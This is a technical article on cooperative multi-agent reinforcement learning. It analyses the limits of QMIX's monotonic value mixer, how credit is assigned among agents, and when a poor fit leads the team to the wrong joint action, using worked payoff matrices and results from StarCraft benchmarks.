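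A smaller example shows how the error can arise. A marine doesn't know whether the enemy behind a hill is weak or strong. With probability 1/4 the enemy is weak, and advancing is worth 4. With probability 3/4 it is strong, and advancing is worth −2. Holding position is worth 0 in both states. Advancing is worth 4 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = −0.5 on average, so the marine should hold.

The marine has one ranking for both states. Assume that it tries both actions equally often and that the mixer then fits the payoffs as closely as that ranking allows:

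| | Weak enemy: advance, hold | Strong enemy: advance, hold | Average sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True payoffs** | 4, 0 | −2, 0 | |
| **Fit if the marine ranks advancing first** | 4, 0 | −1, −1 | 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 |
| **Fit if the marine ranks holding first** | 2, 2 | −2, 0 | 8 × 1/4 = 2 |

When the ranking is wrong for a state, the mixer fits best by giving both actions the same value. Ranking advancing above holding produces the smaller squared error, so the closest fit makes the marine advance. Squaring turns the rare gap of 4 into 16 and the common gap of 2 into 4, whereas the average reward depends on the gaps themselves. Without access to the state, a mixer would fit the average rewards, −0.5 for advancing and 0 for holding, and the marine would hold.

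This result is consistent with Marchesini and colleagues' proof that, for given utilities, the state adds no bias to QMIX. Averaged over the two states, the learned value is 0.25 for advancing and −0.75 for holding, which agrees with the marine's choice. The state instead influenced which utilities the marine learned. Marchesini and colleagues write that the methods may have other biases, and that the mixer's restricted form is itself a bias broad enough to include any that the state could cause.

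### Payoffs without a fixed ranking

Even when every agent observes the whole state, a monotonic mixer cannot represent every payoff. The simplest payoff that it cannot represent rewards two agents for making the same choice:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 | 1 |

If agent 1's utility for A is at least as high as for B, the team value for A must be at least as high as for B in both columns, but in the right column A yields 0 and B yields 1. If B has the higher utility, the team value for B must be at least as high in both columns, but in the left column A's is higher. Equal utilities would require identical rows. No ordering of agent 1's actions fits both columns, and changing the mixer's size or weights won't help.

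A payoff is monotonic if, for every agent and every two of its actions, one action is at least as good as the other whatever the teammates do. Otherwise it is non-monotonic, a term Rashid and colleagues take from Mahajan and colleagues (2019). For a monotonic payoff, we can number each agent's actions from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities, and some monotonic function will map those utilities to the correct payoffs.

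Rashid and colleagues explain the failure intuitively: QMIX cannot represent a payoff if an agent's best action depends on what others do at the same time step. That is correct, but the excluded class is larger, because the whole ranking counts. In this payoff, agent 1 should always play A and agent 2 should always play the right column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 | 9 |
| **B** | 2 | 4 |
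| **C** | 1 | 6 |

Neither agent's best action depends on what its teammate does. The payoff is still non-monotonic, because B is better than C for agent 1 in the left column but worse in the right one. The mixer therefore has to assign a wrong value to an action that agent 1 should never take.

The phrase "at the same time step" narrows what the constraint rules out. A marine's best action may depend on where its comrades stand, what they did a moment ago, or which enemy they have already damaged. All of this is part of the state, and the marine can rank its actions differently whenever its own history reveals the difference. Walking to the right side of the box in the box-pushing task is this kind of coordination. Pushing is different because both agents must push in the same step, and pushing is better than waiting only if the partner pushes too.

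### What the approximation theorem covers

The example of the enemy that one shot will kill is a counterexample to the claim by Rashid and colleagues that a wide enough mixer can approximate any monotonic function. *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Multi-Agent Cognitive Modeling* (2024) repeats the claim for a mixer of the same design. Rashid and colleagues cite *Incorporating Functional Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2009) for their theorem, but in that paper Dugas, Bengio and colleagues prove a different result.

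Dugas and colleagues wanted to estimate the price of a call option, which is the right to buy an asset later at a fixed price. Theory says that this price rises with two inputs and is convex in one of them. They built a network with those properties. Each of its hidden units multiplies one function per input, a softplus for an input in which the result should be convex and a sigmoid for any other:

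f(x) = e^{w_0} + Σ_i e^{w_i} · Π_j g_j(b_ij + e^{v_ij} x_j),

where g_j is the softplus or the sigmoid, and the exponentials keep the weights positive. A QMIX hidden unit adds up its inputs and then applies one activation, so the two networks have different structures.

The theorem also covers a narrower class of functions than all monotonic ones. It says that the product network can approximate any suitably smooth function for which a list of derivatives is non-negative. For two inputs without the convexity requirement, the list is

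f ≥ 0, ∂f/∂x_1 ≥ 0, ∂f/∂x_2 ≥ 0, ∂²f/∂x_1∂x_2 ≥ 0.

The last entry, a cross-derivative, means that raising one input never reduces the effect of the other, which monotonicity alone does not require. Dugas and colleagues point out that even the Black–Scholes formula, the standard model of option prices, violates the conditions in their own application. They also tried a network that adds the softplus and sigmoid functions instead of multiplying them, and say they have no universality proof for it.

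So the theorem does not establish the claim about QMIX. The standard mixer in fact obeys the same condition on cross-derivatives.

### Why one agent can't make another redundant

To see this, differentiate the team value a second time, now with respect to another agent's utility:

∂²Q_tot/∂Q_a∂Q_b = Σ_j w_j · ELU″(z_j) · W_aj · W_bj.

ELU's slope is e^z for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs, so its second derivative is e^z on the left and 0 on the right. Every factor in the cross-derivative is non-negative, so the cross-derivative is too. This depends on the usual choice of α = 1 in ELU's general form, which is α(e^z − 1) for negative z. With α above 1, the slope would drop from α to 1 at zero.

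More layers don't remove the limit. A unit in a later layer applies an activation φ to a weighted sum g of earlier units, plus a bias, and the chain and product rules give

∂²φ(g)/∂Q_a∂Q_b = φ″(g) · ∂g/∂Q_a · ∂g/∂Q_b + φ′(g) · ∂²g/∂Q_a∂Q_b.

The first three factors are non-negative because φ is convex and g is monotonic. In the second term, the derivative of φ is non-negative because φ never decreases, and the cross-derivative of g is non-negative if those of the earlier units are. The units in the first hidden layer have non-negative cross-derivatives, so those in the second do too, and so on to the output.

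Now fix a state and fix the actions of all agents except two. Take two actions for each of these agents and number them 0 and 1, with 1 for the one with the higher utility. Integrating the cross-derivative over both agents' utilities, from the lower to the higher, gives

Q(1, 1) + Q(0, 0) ≥ Q(1, 0) + Q(0, 1).

Functions with this property are called supermodular. The inequality can be rearranged as Q(1, 1) − Q(0, 1) ≥ Q(1, 0) − Q(0, 0), which means that switching agent 1 to its better action adds at least as much when agent 2 has chosen its better action as when it has not. In the small mixer, switching agent 2 adds 0.10 when agent 1's utility is −2 and 0.58 when it is 2. ReLU leads to the same inequality because its slope never decreases.

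For the enemy that one shot will kill, the payoff is 0 if neither marine shoots and 1 otherwise, so the inequality would require 1 + 0 ≥ 1 + 1, which is false. Rescaling the agents' utilities can't fix this, because the inequality depends only on which action has the higher utility. That action must be shooting, since the team value has to rise from 0 to 1 when one marine shoots. Changing the hypernetwork outputs can't fix it either, because the inequality holds for every set of non-negative weights.

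The mixer also can't represent a payoff in which a second helper adds less than the first. For example, if one scout finds the enemy with a probability of 60% and two find it with a probability of 84%, the second adds only 24 percentage points. Rashid and colleagues list avoiding "overkill", meaning more damage than a kill requires, among the skills that a good StarCraft team needs. Overkill is another case in which extra effort adds little or nothing.

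### Convexity is only part of the reason

The mixer is also convex, which further limits the functions it can represent. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) illustrates this limit with the curve x³ between −1 and 1, which bends downwards on its left half. Increasing the hidden layer from 2 to 32 ReLU units did not significantly improve the fit. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) proves that every monotonic ReLU network, whatever its size or depth, differs from √x by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1.

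These one-input examples matter less for QMIX than they seem to, because the mixer's inputs are utilities that the agent networks can rescale, rather than fixed measurements. If the team value should grow like the square root of some quantity, the agent network can output the square root and the mixer can pass it on unchanged.

The standard mixer fails on the redundant shot because it combines non-negative weights with an activation that bends upwards and acts on a weighted sum. Convexity doesn't explain the failure, because max(Q_1, Q_2) is convex and monotonic and reproduces the payoff exactly when the utilities are 0 and 1. The usual way to build this maximum out of ReLU units, Q_1 + ReLU(Q_2 − Q_1), needs a negative weight, which the standard mixer doesn't allow.

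### Activations that avoid the limit

A different activation can remove the limit while the weights stay non-negative:

- **Maxout** outputs the largest of several weighted sums. It can compute max(Q_1, Q_2) directly. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* includes Maxout among the activations that keep a mixer convex, so a mixer can be convex and still represent the redundant shot.
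- **Sigmoid and tanh** level off at the top. If shooting has a utility of 5 and holding fire has 0, tanh(Q_1 + Q_2) is 0 for no shots and above 0.999 for one or two.
- **A concave unit**, such as −ELU(−x), levels off on the right in the same way. A mixer made only of such units would have the opposite defect, since it could represent redundant actions but not the matrix in which both playing B earns 8.

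Runje and Shankaranarayana therefore divide each layer into convex, concave and bounded units, which adds no parameters. They prove that such networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function on a bounded region, using no more layers than the function has inputs. The bounded units are enough for the proof, but networks made mostly of unbounded units were easier to train. They tested the networks on data such as loan defaults and heart disease, not on teams of agents.

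One hidden layer may not be enough, even if its units level off. Mikulincer and Reichman study threshold units, which output 1 once their input reaches a certain level and 0 otherwise. Suppose a function should be 1 at the point (1, 1) and 0 at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Monotonicity allows this because none of the three points is at least as large as another in both coordinates. But with non-negative weights, any unit that is active at (1, 1) is also active at (2, 0) or (0, 2). If the network correctly outputs 1 at (1, 1), its outputs at the other two points therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is wrong by a half or more. QMIX's agents could avoid this particular case by rescaling their utilities, for example by changing 2 to 1.1.

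Mikulincer and Reichman show that threshold networks with three hidden layers can fit any monotonic data exactly. Their construction uses (d + 2) × m units for m data points with d inputs. For the five marines and their 248,832 joint actions, that is about 1.7 million units for one state, compared with 32 hidden units in the standard mixer. They also prove that some sets of m points need at least m units in the first layer. The ability to represent every monotonic payoff is therefore weak evidence of what a mixer of practical size can learn. In *Comparison of universal approximators incorporating partial monotonicity by structure*, Minin, van Bruggen and Daniels (2010) prove universality for another design, which combines minimum and maximum operations. Their result covers functions that are monotonic in only some inputs, which suits QMIX because its mixer must be monotonic in the utilities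 but need not be monotonic in the state.

Rashid and colleagues tried tanh in the mixer to encourage more nonlinear mixing, but they did not discuss redundant actions. The learned mixers were more nonlinear, especially in the battle of three stalkers and five zealots against an equal army, and learning was perhaps slightly faster in some runs. This is weak evidence that the limit does little harm in those battles, since tanh also changes other things, including the gradients. *ConcaveQ* (2023) gives up monotonicity and uses a concave mixer, which it builds by composing convex activations with non-negative weights and reversing the sign of the result.

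### How the classes fit together

Four classes of team value now lie inside one another. VDN's sums form the smallest. The standard mixer can reproduce any of them for a finite set of utilities by choosing biases large enough to keep every hidden unit on the straight part of ELU. Its own class lies within that of all monotonic functions, which in turn lies within that of all functions that satisfy IGM, if one allows the team value to have extra maximisers. One payoff matrix separates each class from the next:

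| Payoffs (top row; bottom row) | Sum | Standard mixer | Any monotonic function | Any function satisfying IGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1; 1, 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 1; 1, 8 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 2; 2, 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 2, 1; 1, 8 | no | no | no | yes |
| 1, 0; 0, 1 | no | no | no | only with extra maximisers |

In the last row, IGM holds in the weaker sense because the agents can agree on an action, such as A. It fails in the stricter sense because no choice of one set of actions per agent gives exactly the two best joint actions as its combinations.

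Baisero and colleagues describe the largest class with a single requirement. A joint action must have the highest team value exactly when every agent's action has the highest utility for that agent. The team values of all other joint actions can be lower by any amount. They call a class "IGM-complete" if it contains all functions that meet this requirement and no others. Some later mixers, including QPLEX, aim to cover this full class.

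Random payoffs show roughly how much each class leaves out. Rashid and colleagues drew one-step games in which the best joint action pays 10 and every other payoff is a random number between 0 and 10. With two agents and two actions each, a third of these matrices are monotonic, because the cell diagonally opposite the 10 must hold the smallest of the other three payoffs. Exactly half of those, or a sixth of all the matrices, also satisfy the inequality that the standard mixer imposes. Practically none can be written as a sum of per-agent utilities, whereas practically all have utilities that satisfy IGM.

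With three actions each, the monotonic share falls to 1 in 240, because only 1,512 of the 362,880 possible orders of nine different payoffs pass the test. With four actions it is about 1 in 1.5 million. Payoffs in real tasks are much more regular than random numbers, since an action that helps when a teammate makes one choice usually helps when the teammate makes others. The shares therefore measure how large the classes are, not how often a team will meet a payoff outside them.

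## How does the mixer share credit among the agents?

The five marines all receive the same reward, whatever each of them did. Working out how much each agent's action contributed to a shared reward is called the credit assignment problem. *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) divides the solutions into explicit and implicit ones. An explicit method compares each action with a baseline. COMA takes the central value of the joint action and subtracts the average value over one agent's possible actions, with its teammates' actions fixed. An implicit method learns the utilities directly from the team reward, without this comparison. QMIX is implicit, and its credit comes from the gradient that passes back through the mixer.

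### The signal each agent receives

For a single time step, the loss is (Q_tot − y)². The target y counts as a constant, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂Q_a = 2(Q_tot − y) · ∂Q_tot/∂Q_a.

The error Q_tot − y is the same for every agent. Only the derivative of the team value Q_tot with respect to an agent's own value Q_a differs between agents, and it acts as that agent's credit.

In the small mixer with utilities 2 and −1, the team value is 0.625 and the derivatives are about 0.72 for agent 1 and 0.48 for agent 2. If the target is 2, the error is −1.375 and the two signals are −1.99 and −1.32, so agent 1 receives about 60% of the total signal and agent 2 about 40%. Both signals are negative, so gradient descent raises both utilities. If training could change the utilities directly, a step size of 0.1 would raise them to 2.20 and −0.87, and the team value to 0.84.

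If the target were −1, both signals would be positive and both utilities would fall, again in the ratio 60 to 40. Because the monotonicity constraint keeps every derivative from being negative, the sign of the signal depends only on the error. The mixer can give an agent a share close to zero, but it cannot raise the utility of one marine's chosen action and lower that of another's for the same time step. Actions that the agents did not choose receive no direct signal, because their utilities never entered the mixer.

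This holds for the signals, but not always for the resulting utilities. When the marines share network weights, an update meant for one marine also changes the others' outputs, and can occasionally outweigh their own signals.

### Separating praise from blame

Agents can still learn who mattered, but only by comparing many experiences. Suppose the team earns 1 if agent 1 fires and 0 if it holds fire, while agent 2's choice between left and right has no effect. The mixer is a plain sum, all utilities start at 0, and each update moves the two chosen utilities by a quarter of the gap between reward and team value:

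| Joint action | Reward | Team value before | Agent 1 after: fire, hold | Agent 2 after: left, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire, left | 1 | 0 | 0.25, 0 | 0.25, 0 |
| hold, left | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25, −0.06 | 0.19, 0 |
| fire, right | 1 | 0.25 | 0.44, −0.06 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| hold, right | 0 | 0.13 | 0.44, −0.09 | 0.19, 0.16 |

After the first experience, going left has as much credit as firing. After four experiences, agent 1 prefers firing by 0.53, while agent 2's two actions differ by only 0.03. With more data, these gaps approach 1 and 0, respectively.

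This works because agent 2 went left both when agent 1 fired and when it did not. If agent 2 had always gone left when agent 1 fired and right when it did not, either agent's action would explain the data equally well, and the updates above would give each agent half the credit. Independent exploration breaks up such correlations between the agents' actions.

The derivatives also determine how large the updates are. *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2021) tracked them in a predator-prey task and found that they grew rapidly throughout training. QMIX's value estimates grew without bound and its performance collapsed. To limit the derivatives, one variant in the paper adds a penalty on their squares to the loss.

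### What VDN's utilities converge to

For VDN, where every derivative is 1, one can work out where this process ends. Take a one-step game with a single state and n agents, and let the data contain every joint action equally often. Write y(u) for the payoff of joint action u, ȳ for the average payoff, and m_a for the average of agent a's utilities. VDN minimises

Σ_u (y(u) − Q_1(u_1) − … − Q_n(u_n))².

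Setting the derivative with respect to Q_a(u_a) to zero means that the errors must cancel out over all joint actions in which agent a plays u_a. Therefore

mean payoff given u_a = Q_a(u_a) + the sum of m_b over all other agents b.

Averaging this over agent a's actions shows that the m's of all agents add up to ȳ. The sum over the other agents is thus ȳ − m_a. If the agents split the average equally, so that m_a = ȳ/n, the result is

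Q_a(u_a) = (mean payoff given u_a) − ((n − 1)/n) · ȳ.

In the matrix with payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 8, the average payoff is 2.5. An agent that plays A gets 0.5 on average, and one that plays B gets 4.5. Subtracting half of 2.5 from each gives utilities of −0.75 for A and 3.25 for B. When both agents play B, the best joint action, their utilities add up to a team value of 6.5 instead of 8. This underestimate causes VDN to choose wrongly in the two-step game.

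Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived a more general version of this formula. They interpret the second term as a counterfactual baseline, so the utility compares what happens when the agent takes this action with what happens on average. This implicit comparison is close to the one COMA makes explicitly, except that VDN multiplies the baseline by (n − 1)/n. If three agents receive a team reward of 6 whatever they do, COMA's comparison gives each agent 0, while VDN gives each agent 2. VDN's utilities must add up to the reward because Q-learning uses their sum as a value estimate.

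The baseline is the same for all of an agent's actions, so it doesn't affect their ranking. In this setting, VDN ranks actions in the same order as an independent learner would, by their average payoff with exploring teammates.

The formula can hold even when the data are not uniform. Wang, Ren and colleagues assume that the agents choose independently, try every action, and can each tell the state from their own observation. The averages are then weighted by how often each action appears in the data, so an agent's credit depends on how its teammates behaved. If both agents play B 95% of the time in the example, the team value for both playing B becomes 7.99, which is almost correct, but the value for both playing A drops to −5.4 when it should be 0.

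The training data can determine whether learning works at all. Wang, Ren and colleagues built a problem with two agents and two states in which VDN's values diverge to infinity under uniform data whenever γ exceeds 0.8. Training was stable with mostly greedy data (ε = 0.1 or 0.01).

That analysis did not cover QMIX's mixer, but the gradient gives a comparable condition for a one-step game. Once training has settled, the errors for each action of each agent must again cancel out, now weighted by the derivative ∂Q_tot/∂Q_a. An agent's utilities therefore depend most on the situations in which this derivative is large.

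### Do utilities measure contributions?

A marine's utility does not measure its contribution to the team, because constants can shift from one agent's utilities to another's without changing the team value. The equal split of ȳ in VDN's formula was therefore only a choice. In VDN, the difference between the same agent's utilities for two actions is fixed and equals the difference in their average payoffs.

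In QMIX, the scale of an agent's utility is arbitrary. Suppose we multiply all of agent 1's utilities in the small mixer by 10 and divide its two weights by 10. The hidden units receive the same inputs as before, so the team value is still 0.625, and agent 1 still ranks its actions in the same order. But its utility is now 20 instead of 2, and the derivative of the team value with respect to that utility is 0.072 instead of 0.72. Agent 1 therefore seems ten times as important if we measure importance by utility, but a tenth as important if we measure it by the derivative. A sufficiently flexible monotonic mixer can undo any strictly increasing rescaling, including a nonlinear one.

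Rescaling an agent's utilities does not affect how much the team value changes when that agent switches actions. Switching agent 1 from its worse action to its better one raises the team value from −1.02 to 0.62, whether its utilities are −2 and 2 or −20 and 20. This change is a more defensible measure of an action's contribution than the utilities, although it depends on what the teammates are doing and is only as accurate as the learned team value.

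### How equal are QMIX's credits?

One might expect a state-dependent mixer to favour different agents at different moments. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting QMIX*, tested this by dividing each agent's derivative by the sum of all the derivatives, which gives shares g_1, …, g_n, and computing the normalised entropy

H = −(g_1 log g_1 + … + g_n log g_n) / log n.

H is 1 when all agents have equal shares of the credit and 0 when one agent has all of it. The median H over all of training was between 0.972 and 0.997 on each of the ten tasks, eight of which were from SMAC. Zhao and colleagues conclude that QMIX hardly discriminates between agents.

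Entropy changes very little near its maximum, so these values make the shares look more equal than they are. The 60 to 40 split in the small mixer has an entropy of 0.97. Among three agents, shares of 45%, 30% and 25% also give 0.97, which is the median for three stalkers against five zealots. The derivatives depend on the scale of the utilities, so comparing them makes sense only if that scale is similar for all agents. Shared network weights make this likely but do not ensure it.

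A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues is more persuasive. They replaced the mixer with one that first adds up the utilities:

Q_tot = w₂ · ELU(w₁ · (Q_1 + … + Q_n) + b₁) + b₂.

Hypernetworks still produce the four numbers from the state, but every agent now has the same derivative. Over five random seeds, this version performed about as well as QMIX on most tasks, slightly worse on a few, and better on MMM2, a SMAC battle with mixed unit types. *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition* (2022) shuffled the order of the utilities before they entered the mixer, so that the mixer could not learn which agent was which, and this did not noticeably hurt performance on two difficult SMAC scenarios. At least on these tasks, QMIX's success does not seem to depend on giving particular agents more credit.

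Both papers nevertheless treat equal credit as a defect and try to correct it. Zhao and colleagues add the entropy H to the loss, which makes the shares less equal, and call the result GRE. They report faster learning and, on the larger battles, better final performance. But on MMM2, forcing the credits to be equal also improved on QMIX, as did making them less equal, so unequal credit can hardly be the whole explanation for the gains.

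The method in *Contrastive Identity-Aware Learning for Multi-Agent Value Decomposition*, CIA, records each agent's derivatives over an entire episode. It then trains the mixer so that this record reveals which agent it belongs to. The paper compared both methods with QMIX on six SMAC scenarios, using five seeds each. The figures are average percentages of test battles won over the last 500,000 training steps, with standard deviations:

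| Scenario | QMIX | QMIX with GRE | QMIX with CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10m_vs_11m | 89 ± 11 | 91 ± 4 | 95 ± 1 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 91 ± 7 | 85 ± 18 | 95 ± 2 |
| 7sz | 33 ± 5 | 28 ± 6 | 29 ± 10 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 36 ± 36 | 12 ± 28 | 49 ± 16 |
| corridor | 58 ± 40 | 56 ± 40 | 80 ± 17 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 38 ± 34 | 9 ± 11 | 87 ± 4 |

GRE did worse than plain QMIX on five of the six scenarios. CIA did better than plain QMIX on five, most clearly on the last, although its designers tuned the strength of the extra loss for each scenario. CIA's success doesn't prove that the credits became more accurate, because a mixer can make agents easy to tell apart by scaling their utilities differently, regardless of which agents deserve credit.

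### Credit from the Shapley value

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a principled definition of a fair share. It is the amount a member adds on joining the team, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. For the enemy that one shot will kill, whichever marine joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, built a learning method on this idea. It minimises the square of

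r + γ Σ_a max Q_a(τ′_a, ·) − Σ_a δ_a Q_a(τ_a, u_a).

The weight δ_a is 1 if the agent took the action it currently rates highest. Otherwise, a small learned network computes a weight of at least 1 from the state, the agent's utility and the average utility of randomly sampled groups of teammates. Setting every weight to 1 gives VDN, so SHAQ differs from VDN only in how it treats lower-rated actions.

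The theory assumes that two groups of agents can always achieve at least as much together as the sum of what they achieve separately. The redundant shot violates this assumption, because two marines together earn no more than one alone. The theory also implies that when all agents act optimally, each receives an equal share of the team value regardless of its role, so even an exact solution would not show whether the decoy or the shooter mattered more in a well-played battle.

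Wang, Gu and colleagues tested SHAQ on predator-prey and 11 SMAC scenarios with five seeds. It solved predator-prey at every penalty they tried, while QMIX did clearly worse at a penalty of 2. On the six harder SMAC scenarios they present in most detail, SHAQ beat every other method except on 6h_vs_8z, where a weighted version of QMIX did better.

SHAQ assigned utilities of 4.29 and 4.06 to two hunters catching a prey together, 3.29 and 3.12 to two next to a prey but not trying to catch it, and 2.47 and 2.84 to two far from any prey. In a battle of three marines against three, a marine facing away from the enemy and out of range had a utility of 0.84, which the SHAQ paper interprets as close to the zero that a useless agent should receive. When all three marines acted well, their utilities were nearly equal, as the theory predicts. But the same was true of VDN and QMIX in that battle, so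 this result is weak evidence for SHAQ's credit rule. In more complicated battles, only SHAQ's utilities stayed nearly equal.

### Credit for pairs and larger groups

Dividing all credit among individuals hides the value of cooperation. Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA²Q*, therefore give the mixer separate terms for single agents and for pairs:

Q_tot = f_0(s) + Σ_i α_i f_i(Q_i) + Σ_{i<j} α_ij f_ij(Q_i, Q_j).

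Each f_i and f_ij is a small network with non-negative weights. The α's are positive and add up to 1, and the mixer computes them from the state and a summary of each agent's history. The mixer remains monotonic, so the same-direction property holds. A team of five marines needs 15 of these terms, and a team of 27 needs 378.

Liu and colleagues compared NA²Q with nine other methods on 12 SMAC scenarios and two versions of level-based foraging, a grid game in which agents must often combine their strength to collect food. Over five seeds, NA²Q performed at or near the top on every task, and its advantage was largest in the hardest battles. In the three scenarios used to test the mixer's terms, adding terms for pairs of agents improved on single-agent terms alone. Adding terms for triples helped further but made the mixer harder to interpret.

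In the foraging game, two agents had weights of only 0.02 and 0.03 individually but 0.10 as a pair, which is consistent with their collecting food together. The contributions are harder to interpret in the battle of three stalkers against five zealots. A stalker luring enemies away had a high contribution of 1.089 at one moment, but over many episodes the agent in this role mostly had negative contributions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its early deaths. The division between individuals and pairs is also not unique, because part of f_i can move into f_ij without changing the team value unless some further rule prevents it. A stronger test of these numbers would be to replay the same moment with one agent's action changed and compare the results.

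Larger groups are expensive to add one term at a time, because n agents form 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, avoid the list with a method called QCoFr, whose mixer adds up continued fractions of the form

1 / (w₁·Q + 1 / (w₂·Q + … )),

where Q is the row of all utilities and each w is a row of weights. A fraction with d levels can represent interactions among up to d agents, and its cost grows only linearly with the size of the team.

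To satisfy IGM, Xu and colleagues replace each reciprocal 1/z with 1/max(|z|, δ), where δ is a small positive constant. This keeps the output positive but doesn't make it rise with the utilities. With one agent, one level and a weight of 1, the fraction falls from 1 to 0.5 as the utility rises from 1 to 2, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee IGM or the same-direction property. In their experiment on three SMAC scenarios, dropping the IGM requirement left performance unchanged or slightly better.

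QCoFr did well against nine other methods on two foraging tasks, six SMAC scenarios and three SMACv2 scenarios, again with five seeds. Part of the gain comes from an extra summary of the agents' histories, trained to predict their best actions, which QCoFr uses to weight its fractions. Even with a single level, QCoFr beat QMIX. Xu and colleagues therefore gave NA²Q the same summary on three very hard scenarios. NA²Q improved but remained clearly behind QCoFr, which suggests that the fractions help too. On 6h_vs_8z, six levels worked best, and adding more reduced performance.

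In a battle of five marines against six, the two pairs concentrating their fire had contributions of 3.884 and 3.339. A badly wounded marine that had left the fight had a contribution of 0.552. Xu and colleagues interpret this as contributing nothing, although they also say the marine retreated to avoid an early death. If its survival helped the team later in the battle, the retreat deserved credit too.

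## When does a poor fit lead the team to the wrong joint action?

If a monotonic mixer can't represent a payoff, it must give some joint actions the wrong value. This can be harmless, because the agents choose the joint action with the highest estimated team value, and that may still be the best one. The error reduces reward only if it changes which joint action has the highest estimate, or if it distorts the training target for an earlier time step.

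### The closest monotonic function

To study these errors separately from imperfect training, *Weighted QMIX* describes an idealised version of QMIX. At each iteration, it computes the correct target for every joint action in every state and then replaces the targets with the closest monotonic function:

ΠQ = the monotonic function q that minimises Σ_u (Q(s, u) − q(s, u))².

This replacement is called a projection. It allows every monotonic function, including those that the standard mixer can't represent.

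For a small payoff matrix, one can find the projection by hand. Choose a ranking of actions for each agent, find the values with the smallest squared error that respect those rankings, and repeat for all other rankings. Where payoffs are in the wrong order for a ranking, the best fit replaces them with their average. Here is the result for a non-monotonic matrix from earlier:

| Joint action | Payoff | Closest monotonic fit | Closest sum (VDN) |
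|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2 | 4/3 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 4/3 | 3 |
| B, A | 1 | 4/3 | 3 |
| B, B | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Both methods lead the team to the best joint action. The monotonic fit also gives that action its correct value, and *Weighted QMIX* proves that this always happens when the agents' separate choices form the best joint action. If the fit gave that action some other value, one could change it to the true payoff and lower any larger values to the same level. The function would still be monotonic and its error would be smaller, so the original fit could not have been the closest.

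The standard mixer doesn't have this guarantee. For the enemy that one shot will kill, the mixer's closest fit gives both marines shooting a value of 1.25, although the payoff is 1. The team still chooses a correct joint action, but the fit overestimates the highest payoff.

The projection may also have several solutions. If two agents receive a reward of 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, *Weighted QMIX* lists two closest fits. Each assigns 1 to one of the matching joint actions and 1/3 to the other three, with a squared error of 2/3. Two more monotonic functions have the same error. Each assigns 0 to one of the mismatched joint actions and 2/3 to the other three, and leads the agents to choose the other mismatch, for a reward of 0. The standard mixer can't represent these two functions because they violate its inequality for actions that make each other redundant.

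The idealised QMIX update can have more than one solution, so it is not a contraction. A contraction brings any two value functions closer together by at least a fixed factor, so repeating it leads to the same solution from every starting point. The usual proof that Q-learning converges relies on its exact update being a contraction when γ is below 1, so that proof does not apply to QMIX's update.

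### A wrong choice with only two actions

The exact projection can also change the choice, and this doesn't require large penalties. Consider this payoff:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 8 | 10 |

Agent 1 should always play B, and agent 2 should then play B as well, for a payoff of 10. But if agent 2 ranks B first, the fit has to replace the 6 and the 0 in the top row with 3 each, for a squared error of 18. If agent 2 ranks A first, the fit has to replace the 8 and the 10 with 9 each, for an error of 2. The closest fit therefore makes agent 2 play A, and the team earns 8.

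The top row determines which joint action the team chooses, even though agent 1 should never play A. This happens because the projection counts errors equally in all four cells, including those that a well-trained team would never visit.

### The three-action game

The best-known example of a wrong choice is Son and colleagues' three-action game, which pays 8 if both agents play the risky action A, −12 if only one does and 0 otherwise. *Weighted QMIX* presents this game as one in which the projection itself fails, and gives a fit in which both agents avoid A. That fit isn't the closest one:

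| How the agents rank A | Fitted values | Squared error | The team's choice pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both first | 8 if both play A, −6 otherwise | 288 | 8 |
| One first, the other last | −12 if only the second agent plays A, about −2.3 otherwise | about 315 | −12 |
| Both last | −8 if anyone plays A, 0 otherwise | 320 | 0 |
| Both last, as published in *Weighted QMIX* | −12 if anyone plays A, 0 otherwise | 400 | 0 |

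The rankings in which at least one agent puts A in the middle all have errors above 360. So the closest monotonic function leads both agents to choose A, and the standard mixer can represent it. *Weighted QMIX* argues that a more accurate value for the best joint action would add more error elsewhere than it removes. In this game it would remove more than it adds, because the published fit is off by 20 on that joint action, which adds 400 to the squared error.

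Yet QMIX failed when Son and colleagues trained it on this game for 20,000 steps with purely random actions. It learned −8.08 for all five joint actions that include A, and between 0.01 and 0.03 for the rest. These values are almost identical to the fit with an error of 320, so training found the best fit for the wrong ranking.

That fit is a local minimum, so no small change reduces its error. To escape it, at least one agent has to stop ranking A last. Utilities change gradually, so at some point A must have the same utility as another action, say C. The mixer then has to give both actions the same values. But A and C yield rewards of 8 and −12 against a teammate who plays A, and −12 and 0 against one who plays B or C. The best common values leave a squared error of 200 in the first case and 72 in each of the other two. The total is 344, more than the fit's 320, so gradient descent with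 small steps won't cross this barrier.

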